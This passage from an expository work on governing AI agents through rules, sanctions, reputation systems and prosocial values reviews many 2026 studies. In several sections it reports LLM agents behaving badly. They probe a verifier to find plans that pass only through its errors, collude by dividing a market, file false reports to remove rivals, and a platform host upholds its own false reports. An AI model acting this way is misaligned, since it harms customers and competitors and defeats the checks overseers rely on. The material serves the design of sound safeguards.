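Regimentation also blocks justified exceptions, as the bollards did when they kept an ambulance out of the park. *Governing Governance* (2017) mentions drivers who have to break the speed limit in an emergency, and Noriega mentions doctors who need to depart from a protocol in unusual cases.

Ghoroghi's building could face such a case too. Suppose the larger power cut would have prevented a blackout at a nearby hospital. Most people in the office might gladly put up with an hour of heat, but the ceiling would still block the plan, and amending it would take far too long.

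If the designer wrote an exception for emergencies in advance, the grid's agent would have a reason to call every shortage an emergency to get a larger reduction. A possible solution is to let a named person override the ceiling at once, warn everyone in the affected rooms, and review the decision afterwards. The ceiling would remain regimented for agents, while penalties would discourage people from misusing the override. For rules with many unforeseeable exceptions, it is better to leave violations possible and judge the agent's justification later.

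### Errors in the check

A regimented rule is only as reliable as the check that enforces it. In the building, a faulty sensor could make the verifier block harmless plans or approve dangerous ones. An attacker who sends false sensor readings, or commands the equipment directly, could bypass the rules without changing them. Ghoroghi therefore wants the system to authenticate its sensors and give the verifier sole control of the equipment.

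The wording of a rule can determine whether mistakes block permitted actions or allow forbidden ones. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into gates for tool calls. Suppose a policy requires a customer's approval for refunds. The gate can require a record of approval, or it can block only refunds that the customer has rejected. If the record is missing, the first version blocks the refund and the second allows it. NOMOS favors the first version for rules about permission, which is sensible when a wrong payment is worse than a delay. A designer might choose the second for a rule that controls access to emergency power.

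Agents can also learn to exploit the check. An operator's agent could submit many slightly different plans to find where the model is least accurate, then choose one that passes only because of the model's error. Ghoroghi suggests limiting the number of attempts and widening the margin where the model has little data. Agents whose plans regularly turn out hotter than predicted would face a penalty, so even a regimented rule may need sanctions to protect it.

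### Appeal and compensation

Wrongful approvals are easier to discover than wrongful refusals. If the verifier approves a plan and the building overheats, thermometers record the mistake. A harmless plan that the verifier refuses is never carried out, so there are no measurements to show that the refusal was wrong. The verifier's ordinary records help little, because they come mostly from comfortable temperatures, while the disputed refusals concern hot rooms.

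Ghoroghi's design has several safeguards for agents whose plans the verifier refuses. The building keeps running on a standing schedule that the verifier has already checked, so a refusal does not leave the equipment without instructions. The verifier also gives its reasons, which allowed the operator's agent to find an acceptable plan within half a minute. If the operator still thinks the verifier was wrong, it can appeal to an independent body, where people decide the case.

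That body can rerun the refused plan on a more detailed model, using the actual weather and occupancy. It can also check how accurate the verifier was for approved plans that came close to the limit, and whether the sensors were working. These methods give only an estimate. The ceiling applies only where people are present, so the operator could gather better evidence by testing similar plans on an empty floor at the weekend.

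An appeal depends on good records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends that a gate produce a signed, timestamped record of every decision to allow or block an action, including the policy check and the outcome. Prevention can therefore make later investigation easier, although a record of a blocked action cannot show what the action would have done.

The appeal will come too late to save the original deal, so an operator who wins needs compensation for the lost payment and any penalty owed to the grid. In Ghoroghi's design, any measured breach automatically opens an investigation. People harmed by a wrongful approval should receive compensation too, but money is a poorer remedy for them because they feel the heat immediately and may be unable to leave, which is another reason to apply the margin to the ceiling in advance.

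Ghoroghi leaves open who should pay. The candidates are the building's owner, the company that maintains the verifier, the firms that supply the agents, and a common fund to which agents contribute according to use. The choice affects how cautious the verifier will be. If the maintenance company pays only when people overheat, it gains by widening the margin and refusing more plans. Making it liable for wrongful refusals too would reduce this bias but not remove it, because those errors are harder to prove. A common fund avoids the bias but gives the company less reason to improve the model.

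### How the ranking of criteria affects the choice

Designers with different priorities would sometimes disagree about whether to prevent violations or punish them. Suppose agents would send a system 1,000 commands a month, 20 of them harmful. The designer can block commands that fail a check, or allow all commands and penalise the harmful ones afterwards. Suppose also that the penalties would deter half of the harmful commands.

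| | Harmful commands that take effect | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 2 | 40 |
| Penalties | 10 | 0 |

If each wrongful refusal loses 10 points, blocking loses 400 points in refusals but prevents eight more harmful commands than penalties do. A designer who ranks efficiency first should therefore block if each harmful command loses more than 50 points, and otherwise use penalties. With a better check that wrongly refuses only eight commands, blocking would be worthwhile if each harmful command lost more than 10 points.

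A designer with a hard safety limit of five harmful commands a month has to block such commands, even if each one loses only 20 points. Under strict priority for safety, the designer would keep widening the margin as long as this prevented any more harm. In the office building, that would eventually stop the operator from selling any reduction.

A designer who puts moral values first may favour either method, depending on the value. Concern for people outside the bargain supports blocking, because fining the operator doesn't cool the rooms. In the office building, a designer who cared only about total benefit might accept the first plan's 20% risk of exceeding 28 degrees if the grid paid enough, but one who guarantees everybody a tolerable temperature would refuse at any price.

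Liberty is a reason to prefer penalties to prevention, because principals can still decide that breaking a rule is worth the penalty. The right to a hearing is another, since an institution can hear an agent's case before fining it, while a gate has to allow or block an action before it takes place. Privacy may also favour penalties if occasional inspections are enough to enforce them, since a governor has to read every message.

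These differences matter most when the harm is moderate or the check makes many mistakes. Almost any ranking would favor blocking commands that could destroy the cooling equipment, provided the check is reliable, and leaving the carbon allowance to an audit, because the verifier has no accurate forecast on which to base a refusal.

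## Detecting violations and setting sanctions

An audit will keep a building's operator within its carbon allowance only if the operator expects to lose at least as much as it gains by exceeding the allowance. The expected loss depends on the chance that the audit finds the excess and the size of the penalty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues apply this reasoning to software agents, which they assume would break a norm whenever doing so was profitable.

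### The deterrence condition

Let *G* be the gain from a violation, *p* the chance that the institution detects and penalises it, and *S* the loss if it does. A violation then earns *G* − *pS* on average. A self-interested principal has no reason to want it if the result is zero or less, so the sanction deters when

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

The sanction must therefore be at least *G*/*p*. If a violation gains 100 points and the institution detects one in four, the sanction must be at least 400. Over four violations, the violator then gains 400 points and loses 400 on average. *S* covers everything the violator loses, so the institution could take back the 100 points and add a fine of 300. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) gives a simpler condition, that the sanction must exceed the largest gain from a violation, but this is enough only if detection is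 certain.

Designers can easily overestimate *p*, because someone has to notice the violation, report it and prove it. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten language-model agents that could steal from and intimidate one another. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. In one version, a signed record of every action proved every true report, but agents reported only about one offence in three. The expected penalty was therefore about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points, which was less than the gain. In another version, where proof depended on witnesses, the expected penalty was about 34 points. To deter intimidation, the sanction would have had to be about 240 points with the signed record and 500 with witnesses.

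Wrongful sanctions also weaken deterrence. Suppose the institution penalises a compliant agent with probability *q*. A compliant agent then loses *qS* on average, so a violation adds only (*p* − *q*) × *S* to the expected loss, which must match the gain from the violation. If *p* is 25% and *q* is 5%, the sanction must rise from 400 to 500, and a principal that does nothing wrong loses 25 points on average. If *q* is 15%, the sanction must be 1,000 and the innocent principal loses 150 on average. If the institution is equally likely to penalise compliant and violating agents, no sanction is large enough to deter violations.

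A large sanction may also be impossible to collect. If a marketplace can take only the 150 points that a principal deposited, it must detect at least two thirds of violations to deter those that gain 100. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds that an agent forfeits for a violation, payments held in escrow until the work is verified, and public audit records that affect an agent's future contracts. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) that a sanctioned agent can return in slightly altered form, so the marketplace should attach the bonds, payments and records to a verified principal.

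Finally, the condition assumes that whoever decides what the agent does cares about the loss. One agent in the simulated town had a profile instructing it to create conflict. In the test where agents could report offences from anywhere, it committed 233 of the 272 offences and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next offence was one hour of game time. The other nine agents committed 28 offences when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when the record proved every true report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues caution that agents in the second case were also told that proof was certain, which may have mattered as much as the proof itself.

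Larger fines might not have stopped the main offender, whereas its principal could have rewritten the profile. Sanctions therefore need to reach someone who can change the agent. Designers also can't simply copy sanctions that work on people, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that language models behave differently from people when a game lets players punish one another.

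### Governance graphs

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built their rulebook with automatic penalties around a *governance graph*. It is a diagram of the statuses an agent can have, with arrows for the permitted changes between them. Three components put it into effect:

- The *manifest* is a public file that sets out the graph, the penalties and the conditions for each change of status. It stays fixed during a run.
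- The *Oracle* is a detector. It compares public market data with fixed thresholds and opens a case when the data suggest a violation. It is an ordinary program and does not use a language model.
- The *Controller* checks that the manifest allows the proposed change of status, applies the penalty and records the evidence in a permanent log.

Because the detector and the Controller are separate, a false alarm can lead only to a penalty that the manifest already allows. Principals can also look up the consequences of a violation in advance.

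| Status | Consequence | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | A public notice | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Sustained compliance, or credits |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A fined firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looks competitive again, and can use it to lower its fine by one level. At the highest level, the fine takes 100% of the firm's profit, so the firm earns nothing that round whatever it does, and the prospect of a lower fine is its only financial reason to start complying.

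### Sanctions in a two-firm market

The experiment used two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, each firm's language-model agent decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm made one product and left the other to its rival.

An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose one firm can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. The price of each product is 100 minus the number of units sold. "Competing" means the firms are in a Nash equilibrium. Customers' benefit is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

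| | Competing | Dividing the market |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm | 722 | 900 |
| Customers' benefit | 1,344 | 900 |
| Total benefit | 2,789 | 2,700 |

Each firm gains 178 a round from the division. A 35% fine imposed every round would take 315 of its 900 and make competition more profitable. If the detector caught the division in only half the rounds, the fine would average about 158 a round, less than the gain, and the institution would need the 75% level.

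Stopping the collusion raises total benefit by only about 3%, because competing firms make some units at the higher cost. The main effect is to move money from firms to customers, whose benefit rises by almost half. A designer who looked only at total benefit might conclude that enforcement was hardly worth its cost.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested six pairings of models. Three paired a model with a copy of itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired two different models. There were three conditions, with 90 runs in each. The firms had no rules in the first condition, and in the second their instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, the governance graph was in force. The researchers called collusion severe when production was far more specialised, or far more concentrated in one firm, than in the competitive equilibrium.

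| | No governance | Written rule alone | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions reduced average collusion in all six pairings. The written rule had little effect overall, and collusion between two copies of GPT-5 Mini was higher with it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), however, a plain instruction lowered prices. Total profit was 16% lower with sanctions than with no governance. That difference includes both fines and money that customers kept because of greater competition, so it does not measure how much customers gained.

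The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. A perfect deterrent would rarely have to penalise anyone, so the sanctions seem to have worked largely by correcting firms after they had begun to divide the market. Correction after the fact is good enough for overpricing but would not be for irreversible harm.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because firms in the third condition also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify production. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would have separated the two effects. The detector also relied partly on specialisation and concentration, the same measures used to judge success. A firm that diversified just enough to satisfy the detector would therefore have improved the results even if it was not really competing.

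High prices and specialisation are only indirect evidence of collusion. In the invented example, a competing firm also makes more of its cheaper product, 23 units against 13 of the other. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how a firm would react if its rival undercut it, which ordinary market data may never reveal. Prices can move together even when each firm is only maximising its current profit. An operator could run copies of the agents in a simulated market, cut one firm's price and see whether the other retaliates, but only if the agents' principals supplied the copies.

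The detector also had an unusually easy task because there were only two firms, nobody could enter or leave the market, and the firms had no way to hide an agreement in messages. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted the governance graph to a barter market with 18 agents, to which 16 cheats were gradually added. With the graph, the honest agents gained an average of 1,288 points over the whole run, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to one another. They also shared the gains more equally than under any of the other seven arrangements. They gained more, 1,556 points, when a neutral mediator carried out trades so that neither side could cheat. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between 1,288 and 1,209 may be due to chance.

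### Reports from other agents

A central detector can find only the violations that appear in its own data. Other agents may notice a misleading advertisement or a broken promise sooner, but they need a reason to report it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes how each agent would rather leave punishment to someone else when punishing is costly. In Ng and Shen's market, an arrangement that let agents pay to punish cheats had the worst result, 685 points.

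A complaints court came second to last, with 852. An agent gave up 1 point to file a complaint, received 3 points in compensation if it succeeded, and was fined another 2 if it was rejected. Complaining was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 60%. The court checked complaints against a public ledger, so a genuine victim should have been fairly sure of winning, but few agents complained. Fees meant to discourage false complaints may also have discouraged true ones.

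Reporters also risk retaliation. Even in the test where reporting was easiest, offenders in the simulated town committed 32 offences against agents that had reported them. Hiding the reporter's name might help, but it would make it harder for the accused to show that the report came from a rival with something to gain.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied false reports in three simulated environments. Marketing agents competed for attention on a social network, chatbot services competed for users, and fishing companies shared a lake. Any agent could report another, and a successful report removed the target for the rest of the run. Half the agents in each environment were inclined to break the norms, because the researchers had either trained them on unrelated bad examples, such as harmful advice, or prompted them to win aggressively. Some of these prompts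 also included hints or instructions to misuse the reporting system.

The trained agents had seen no examples of reporting, but they filed many false reports against rivals on the social network and in the chatbot market. Their reports at the lake were mostly accurate. An agent benefits from removing a marketing rival whether or not that rival has broken a norm, while the agents at the lake had a direct interest in removing those that overfished. Designers can therefore expect more false reports where agents gain from a competitor's absence.

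The study compared five ways of handling reports:

| Mechanism | What it does with a report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the reported agent | Any false report succeeds |
| Checked | Removes the agent only if a small language model confirms the violation | A false reporter loses nothing and can try again |
| Backfire | Does the same, but removes the reporter if the check fails | Treats an honest mistake like deliberate abuse |
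| RepVote | Weights reports by the reporter's reputation before deciding whether to check | A reporter can offset false reports with true ones |
| EscRepVote | Does the same, with a growing penalty for each false report | Early mistakes still count much later |

Under the naive mechanism, compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as violators on the social network and in the chatbot market.

### The reputation formula

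The last two mechanisms calculate a reporter's reputation as

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty)

where *v* is the number of its reports that a check has confirmed. A new agent starts at 2/3. If *f* is the number of reports that a check has rejected, the penalty is *f* under equal weighting. Under the escalating version, it is 3 for the first false report, another 6 for the second, another 9 for the third, and so on. After two false reports and no true ones, the reputations are

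- equal weighting: 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.40
- escalating penalties: 2 / (3 + 3 + 6) = 0.17

Each report adds the reporting agent's reputation to a suspicion score for the reported agent. When that score reaches 2/3, the system checks the reported agent's recent actions, updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score and resets it. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After two false reports, an agent needs to file two more reports to trigger a check under equal weighting, and four under escalating penalties. A false report reduces the future influence of the agent that filed it but never removes that agent.

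Equal weighting leaves room for abuse because true reports offset false ones too easily. Ye and Steinhardt calculated how many false reports an agent could file without its reputation falling below the starting level. Out of 300 reports, their formulas allow 100 false ones under equal weighting. A fixed penalty of 3 for each false report would reduce this to 42, and escalating penalties reduce it to 9.

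The researchers tested each mechanism in 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of norm-breaking agent. They scored how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing compliant agents, with 1 meaning no better than chance. The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire scored as high as 6.83 when agents were explicitly instructed to abuse the system, because their many false reports got them removed, but only 0.72 among the trained chatbot agents. Escalating penalties are therefore safer for an operator who does not know what kind of abuse to expect.

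Over a longer period, the same formula becomes unfair to honest agents. A reporter that is right 95% of the time has a reputation of about 0.68 after 100 reports, but only 0.38 after 400. The penalty grows with the square of the number of mistakes, while the credit for true reports grows only in proportion to their number. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much. The operator of a permanent marketplace could let old mistakes expire, as warnings do in a governance graph. Patient abusers could then wait for their records to clear, but they could file only a few false reports in each period.

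Even a good formula depends on who checks the reports. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents of their town among three organisations and let one of them host the platform. In one version, they programmed the host to cheat, and it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against other organisations' agents and rejected all 42 complaints about its own agent. In another version, every organisation kept its own copy of the record, and a report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused's found the offence there. None of the 55 false reports succeeded. The researchers had designed the record system themselves, and the agents had no means of attacking it. The test did not cover two organisations cheating together.

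### Proportionate sanctions

Many combinations of detection rate and sanction size satisfy the deterrence condition. If a marketplace inspects one trade in a hundred, a violation that gains 100 points needs a sanction of at least 10,000. Inspecting a quarter of all trades would lower that minimum to 400 but require 25 times as many inspections. Inspections use resources, while a fine only moves money between parties, so a designer who maximises total benefit would prefer rare inspections and very large fines.

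One objection on grounds of fairness is that the few violators who are caught are punished for all those who escape. Another is that a mistaken fine of 10,000 could ruin an innocent firm. Limiting the severity of sanctions answers both objections. If no sanction may exceed five times the gain from a violation, the institution has to detect at least one violation in five to keep violations unprofitable. It must therefore inspect more of what agents do, which either takes more money or reduces privacy.

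Designers also have to decide whether to base the sanction on the violator's gain or on the harm to others. Suppose an agent gains 100 points by drawing extra power and its neighbours lose 20. If the expected sanction is 20, the agent will draw the power, and total benefit rises by 80. If the expected sanction is 100 or more, the agent has no reason to draw it. A sanction based on harm lets agents break a norm when they gain more than others lose, so it suits norms that protect efficiency, provided those harmed receive compensation. It does not suit norms that protect people from treatment that no gain to the violator should excuse, such as the disclosure of their medical records.

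A fixed fine also gives an agent that is going to overcharge no reason to overcharge by less, because it pays the same fine at 1% as at 50%. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines alone do not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra tested expected damages on pairs of pricing agents. Under the instructions that had led to the highest prices, damages brought prices close to the competitive level, while a written warning only reduced the overpricing. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect, so changing the market can sometimes make penalties unnecessary.

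### Hearings and liability

In the market experiment, the Controller fined firms without hearing from them. A firm might have specialised because its rival's costs had risen, which the detector could not see. As a safeguard against hasty punishment, the institution refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough, and it suspended firms only 12 times. But waiting for more of the same evidence does not help a firm if the data leave out its innocent explanation.

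A fairer procedure could issue warnings automatically, hold each fine in escrow until the firm has had a chance to respond, and require a hearing before any suspension. The threat would remain credible because the firm would lose the use of the money in the meantime, but the institution could return the full amount if it had made a mistake. Most fines would probably go uncontested, leaving people time for the difficult cases.

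An agent has no money of its own, so someone else has to pay its fine. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions can be unfair to organisations whose agents learned to collude without being programmed to. But the principal chose to use the agent and keeps its profits. If principals paid nothing for unplanned violations, they would benefit from not checking what their agents do.

A compromise is to take back the gain in every case and add a penalty only if the principal ignored a warning or could reasonably have prevented the violation. This weakens deterrence, because if one violation in four is detected, a violator that gains 100 points from a first violation would lose only 25 on average. Escalating sanctions that begin with a warning have the same weakness, since a warning takes nothing away from the violator. Both approaches are reasonable when the violator can repair the harm but too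 lenient otherwise.

Sometimes the principal is the wrong party to sanction. If hundreds of agents break a norm because of the same flaw in a commercial model, fining each principal will not repair the model, and most of the principals had no way of finding the flaw. The company that supplies the model should then bear at least part of the cost.

Penalties can also discourage principals from looking for violations by their own agents, because whatever they find could be used against them. Idowu and colleagues propose reducing penalties for those who come forward, most of all for the first. Competition authorities already do this with companies. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. For agents, the offer could be limited to principals that also hand over their logs and correct the fault, so that nobody can gain immunity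 for a violation they intend to repeat.

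## Relying on the agents' own values

Sanctions cannot deter a violation that nobody can prove. An agent that reviews a contract carelessly, for example, may leave the same records as one that reviews it well. A designer could try to avoid this problem by admitting only *prosocial* agents, which value others' welfare as well as their own payoff. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that even the best rules for selfish agents will always leave unclaimed some benefit that prosocial agents could obtain.

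### Hidden effort and the prosocial weight

In one of their examples, two firms' agents build software together. The firms can use a contract to make both agents contribute, but not to check how carefully they work. The table shows each firm's gain when both contribute. The numbers are invented, but they follow the formula that Huang and colleagues used to build their test games.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
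|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A is careless** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Without the contract, selfish agents would both refuse to cooperate, and each firm would lose 2. With it, they contribute, but both being careful is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent can raise its gain from 10 to 12 by being careless. In the best equilibrium, one agent is careful and the other is not, for a total of 19. If neither can predict which of them will be careful, each is careful a third of the time and gains 8 on average. The contract therefore raises the total from −4 to between 16 and 19, out of a possible 20.

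Huang and colleagues describe an agent's concern for others with a *prosocial weight*, λ:

value of an outcome to the agent = own gain + λ × total gain

A selfish agent gives the total a weight λ of 0. The total includes the agent's own gain, so an agent with λ = 1 counts a point for the other firm as half a point for its own, and an agent with a very high λ counts them almost equally. If B is careful, A values being careful at 10 + 20λ and being careless at 12 + 19λ. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to be careful when each has a λ of at least 2.

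### The theorem and its main assumption

The theorem concerns contracts whose terms can distinguish between only some states of the world. Suppose careful work is worth the effort only on delicate jobs, but the contract's terms cannot distinguish delicate jobs from routine ones. Any fixed level of care the contract requires will then be wrong for some jobs.

A gap in the contract does not by itself cause a loss, because the agents may have information that the contract leaves out. For example, two agents that need to meet on whichever of two servers is working will do so without a rule if both know which one it is. When agents are selfish, the gap reduces welfare only if an agent can also gain by departing from the best outcome.

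Huang and colleagues therefore add an assumption, which they call Property 5. It holds if, under every contract the designer could use, there is some chance of a state in which no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem then follows in two steps:

1. In those states, selfish agents settle on something worse than the best outcome.
2. In all other states they can at most equal it, so their average total is lower than the best possible average.

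The theorem assumes that some states have no efficient equilibrium, which is already most of its conclusion. It also guarantees only a small minimum loss, equal to the probability of the rarest state times the smallest possible shortfall. If these are 1% and 1 point, the minimum loss is 0.01 points.

The theorem's importance depends on when Property 5 holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in social dilemmas where an agent can gain by departing from the best outcome without changing any evidence the contract can use. It also holds where the temptation to depart exceeds any penalty or reward the designer can apply, such as the loss of a small deposit.

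The assumption can fail even when no one can observe effort, because the result may still be observable. Suppose the total gain can be verified, and the two firms' contract fines each firm 3 points whenever that total is below 20. An agent that is careless while the other is careful now gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by being careful, and being careful is the better choice whatever the other agent does. But a firm that did nothing wrong also pays the fine when its partner is careless, and both firms could be fined because of an accident.

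The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more general objection in 1999, arguing that parties who can't describe future events may still be able to forecast the payoffs and write an equally good contract based on them. The parties must commit not to renegotiate, which critics find unrealistic for people. Software can lock a contract more easily, so this may be less of an obstacle for agents, but forecasting the payoffs remains hard.

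Property 5 is therefore more plausible for the quality of legal advice, where effort and results are both hard to prove, than for electricity use, which a meter records. Even where it holds, prosocial agents can close the gap only if they know which outcome is best, which requires, for example, being able to tell a delicate job from a routine one.

### Experiments on five models

Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 one-shot games with GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two copies of a model played either a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as one night of the shared reserve, or a *stag hunt*, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too. In half the games, each player also chose a hidden level of effort. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the total, and gave the rest neither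 instruction.

| Games that reached the best outcome (prisoner's dilemma, hidden effort) | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be selfish | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Told to be prosocial | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The paper calls these figures efficiency, but they are the share of games that reached the single best outcome, so a near miss counts as a failure. The 38.9% figure therefore understates how well selfish agents did with enforced contracts, since their payoffs were 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. In the games without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts was only 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance. So when contracts could cover everything that mattered, they accounted for most of the agents' success.

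The last row is weak evidence about moral character because every agent could see all the payoffs. A prosocial agent only had to find the largest total and choose the matching action.

The middle row, where models had no instruction about whom to serve, is more informative for designers. These models rarely reached the best outcome without a contract but usually did with one, even if nobody enforced it. At least some of the prompts told agents to honour their commitment, so the models may have been following that instruction. A disposition to keep promises could be more useful than general concern for others, because an institution can specify what the promise covers.

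Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's prosocial weight when it had neither instruction, using games with no contract and no hidden effort. The estimate was about 4 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for the other three. They conclude that most of these models will not close the gap without deliberate changes. But the same models mostly reached the best outcome when they had a contract, so a weight estimated in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another.

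The researchers also ran 900 longer simulations in which five agents fished a lake for up to 12 months. In the basic version, the lake started with 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained after each month's catch doubled, up to that limit. Each agent could therefore take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake, for a group total of 600 tons over the year. All-prosocial groups caught about 120 tons more than all-selfish ones, and their lakes lasted about four months longer.

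Enforced contracts did not increase the catch, and in the basic version they reduced it by about 28 tons. The agents could easily have written a limit of 10 tons each, but they often chose much lower limits and kept them. They revised an inefficient contract in only about one round in eight. These results are evidence against letting these models write their own rules, but they do not support the theorem, because a competent designer could have written the best contract.

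Expecting enforcement also changed behaviour. In a smaller test on Grok alone, agents broke the same agreement in 27% of one-shot decisions when told nobody would enforce it, and in 4% when told somebody would.

### Exploitation by selfish agents

The theory assumes that all agents have the same prosocial weight, but in an open society the weights will vary. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse, and that it gains the largest advantage over the others when it is the only one exploiting them.

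The software example shows why principals may not choose prosocial agents. Suppose the contract is in force, and each firm can use an agent that is either selfish or prosocial with a weight above 2. With two prosocial agents, each firm gets 10 points. If one firm switches to a selfish agent, that firm gets 12 and the other gets 7. If both switch, and neither agent can predict the other's effort, each firm gets 8 on average. The dilemma therefore moves from the agents' choice of effort to the principals' choice of agent. Each firm does better with a selfish agent whatever the other firm does, although both would prefer two prosocial agents.

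A contract still protects a prosocial agent from the worst losses when it meets a selfish one. If suitable payoffs are chosen for the rest of the game, the prosocial agent loses 8 points without a contract, while the selfish agent gains 18. With the contract, the prosocial agent gains 7 and the selfish agent gains 12. An institution that hopes to benefit from prosocial agents therefore has a reason to write rules that limit their losses.

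### Concern for the total can backfire

A society of entirely prosocial agents can do worse than a selfish one. Suppose two delivery agents, A and B, can each take an old or a new route. Mill Street and Park Street each take 2 minutes if one agent uses the street and 4 if both do. A's new route follows Mill Street, and its old route follows Park Street plus a 3-minute detour. B's new route follows Park Street, and its old route follows Mill Street plus a 3-minute detour. The table shows A's and B's travel times in minutes.

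| | B: old route | B: new route |
|---|---|---|
| **A: old route** | 5, 5 | 7, 4 |
| **A: new route** | 4, 7 | 2, 2 |

Selfish agents both take the new route because it is faster whatever the other does, and the total is 4 minutes. If two agents that care only about the total start on the old routes, neither switches, because switching alone would raise the total from 10 minutes to 11. They could reach the 4-minute total by agreeing to switch together, but concern for the total does not by itself produce that agreement.

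This is a *congestion game*, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 result that altruism can be harmful in such games, but argue that these games are not social dilemmas because no action is always the cooperative one. That is correct under their definition, but a designer still has to deal with congestion on roads, networks and servers.

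Altruism can reduce congestion in some settings and increase it in others. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) bounds the total delay in equilibrium when each agent uses only one resource and delays rise in proportion to use. If all agents are selfish, total delay can be up to a third above the minimum. This limit falls to a fifth if half the agents are completely altruistic, and to zero if all are. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes a similar improvement when there are so many agents that each adds a negligible amount of traffic. But Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that on some networks a mixture of altruistic and selfish agents causes more congestion than selfish agents alone. They look for conditions that guarantee an improvement on networks built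 by joining roads end to end or side by side.

Language models can also be wrong about how to serve total welfare. In a shared-resource test from the research programme POLIS, Abdullah X gave four agents 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw the needs and values of all four tasks and submitted one request. If the requests exceeded the capacity, the system cut them all in proportion. When GPT-4.1 Mini agents were told to serve only their own principals, they requested what they needed and reached an efficiency of 0.997 out of 1. When told to serve total welfare, they reached only 0.825.

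A possible explanation is that some agents, in their reasoning, treated the instruction as a reason to request enough for the whole system. Suppose the tasks need 40, 20, 20 and 20 units. If every agent asks for its own need, each gets it. If every agent asks for 100, each gets 25, so the largest task is short by 15 units while the others have 5 units each that they can't use.

Abdullah X found this drop only after the main analysis, in one of four models and across 24 simulated cases, so it is a hypothesis that needs a new test. The selfish agents were also unusually restrained, and more calculating ones might exaggerate their requests when capacity is short.

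Rules recovered most of the lost efficiency. A hidden limit of 30 units per agent raised efficiency to 0.958, and a congestion charge raised it to 0.968. When the agents could see the limit, efficiency was only 0.903. Across all four models, some agents that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30 when they could see the limit. This happened in 16 of 256 decisions by agents told to serve total welfare, compared with 7 of 256 by agents told to serve themselves. A short instruction to request only what the task needed stopped this in both groups, so a specific norm was more useful for these agents than a general instruction to serve total welfare.

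### Rules that do not require kindness

In an open ecosystem, as Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, designers cannot assume that every agent has the same moral instructions, or that those instructions will survive pressure to perform. The alternative is to make cooperation pay for selfish agents. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of doing so. They told six language models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma in which

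- both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect
- a player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.

Under *repetition*, the same players stay together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. A player that defects gains 1 point now, but if its partner never forgives, it earns 1 point less in each of the remaining rounds, which average four.

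*Reputation* gives players new partners each round and shows them their partners' records.

*Mediation* lets players hand their decision to a third party with a published plan, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, and otherwise defect".

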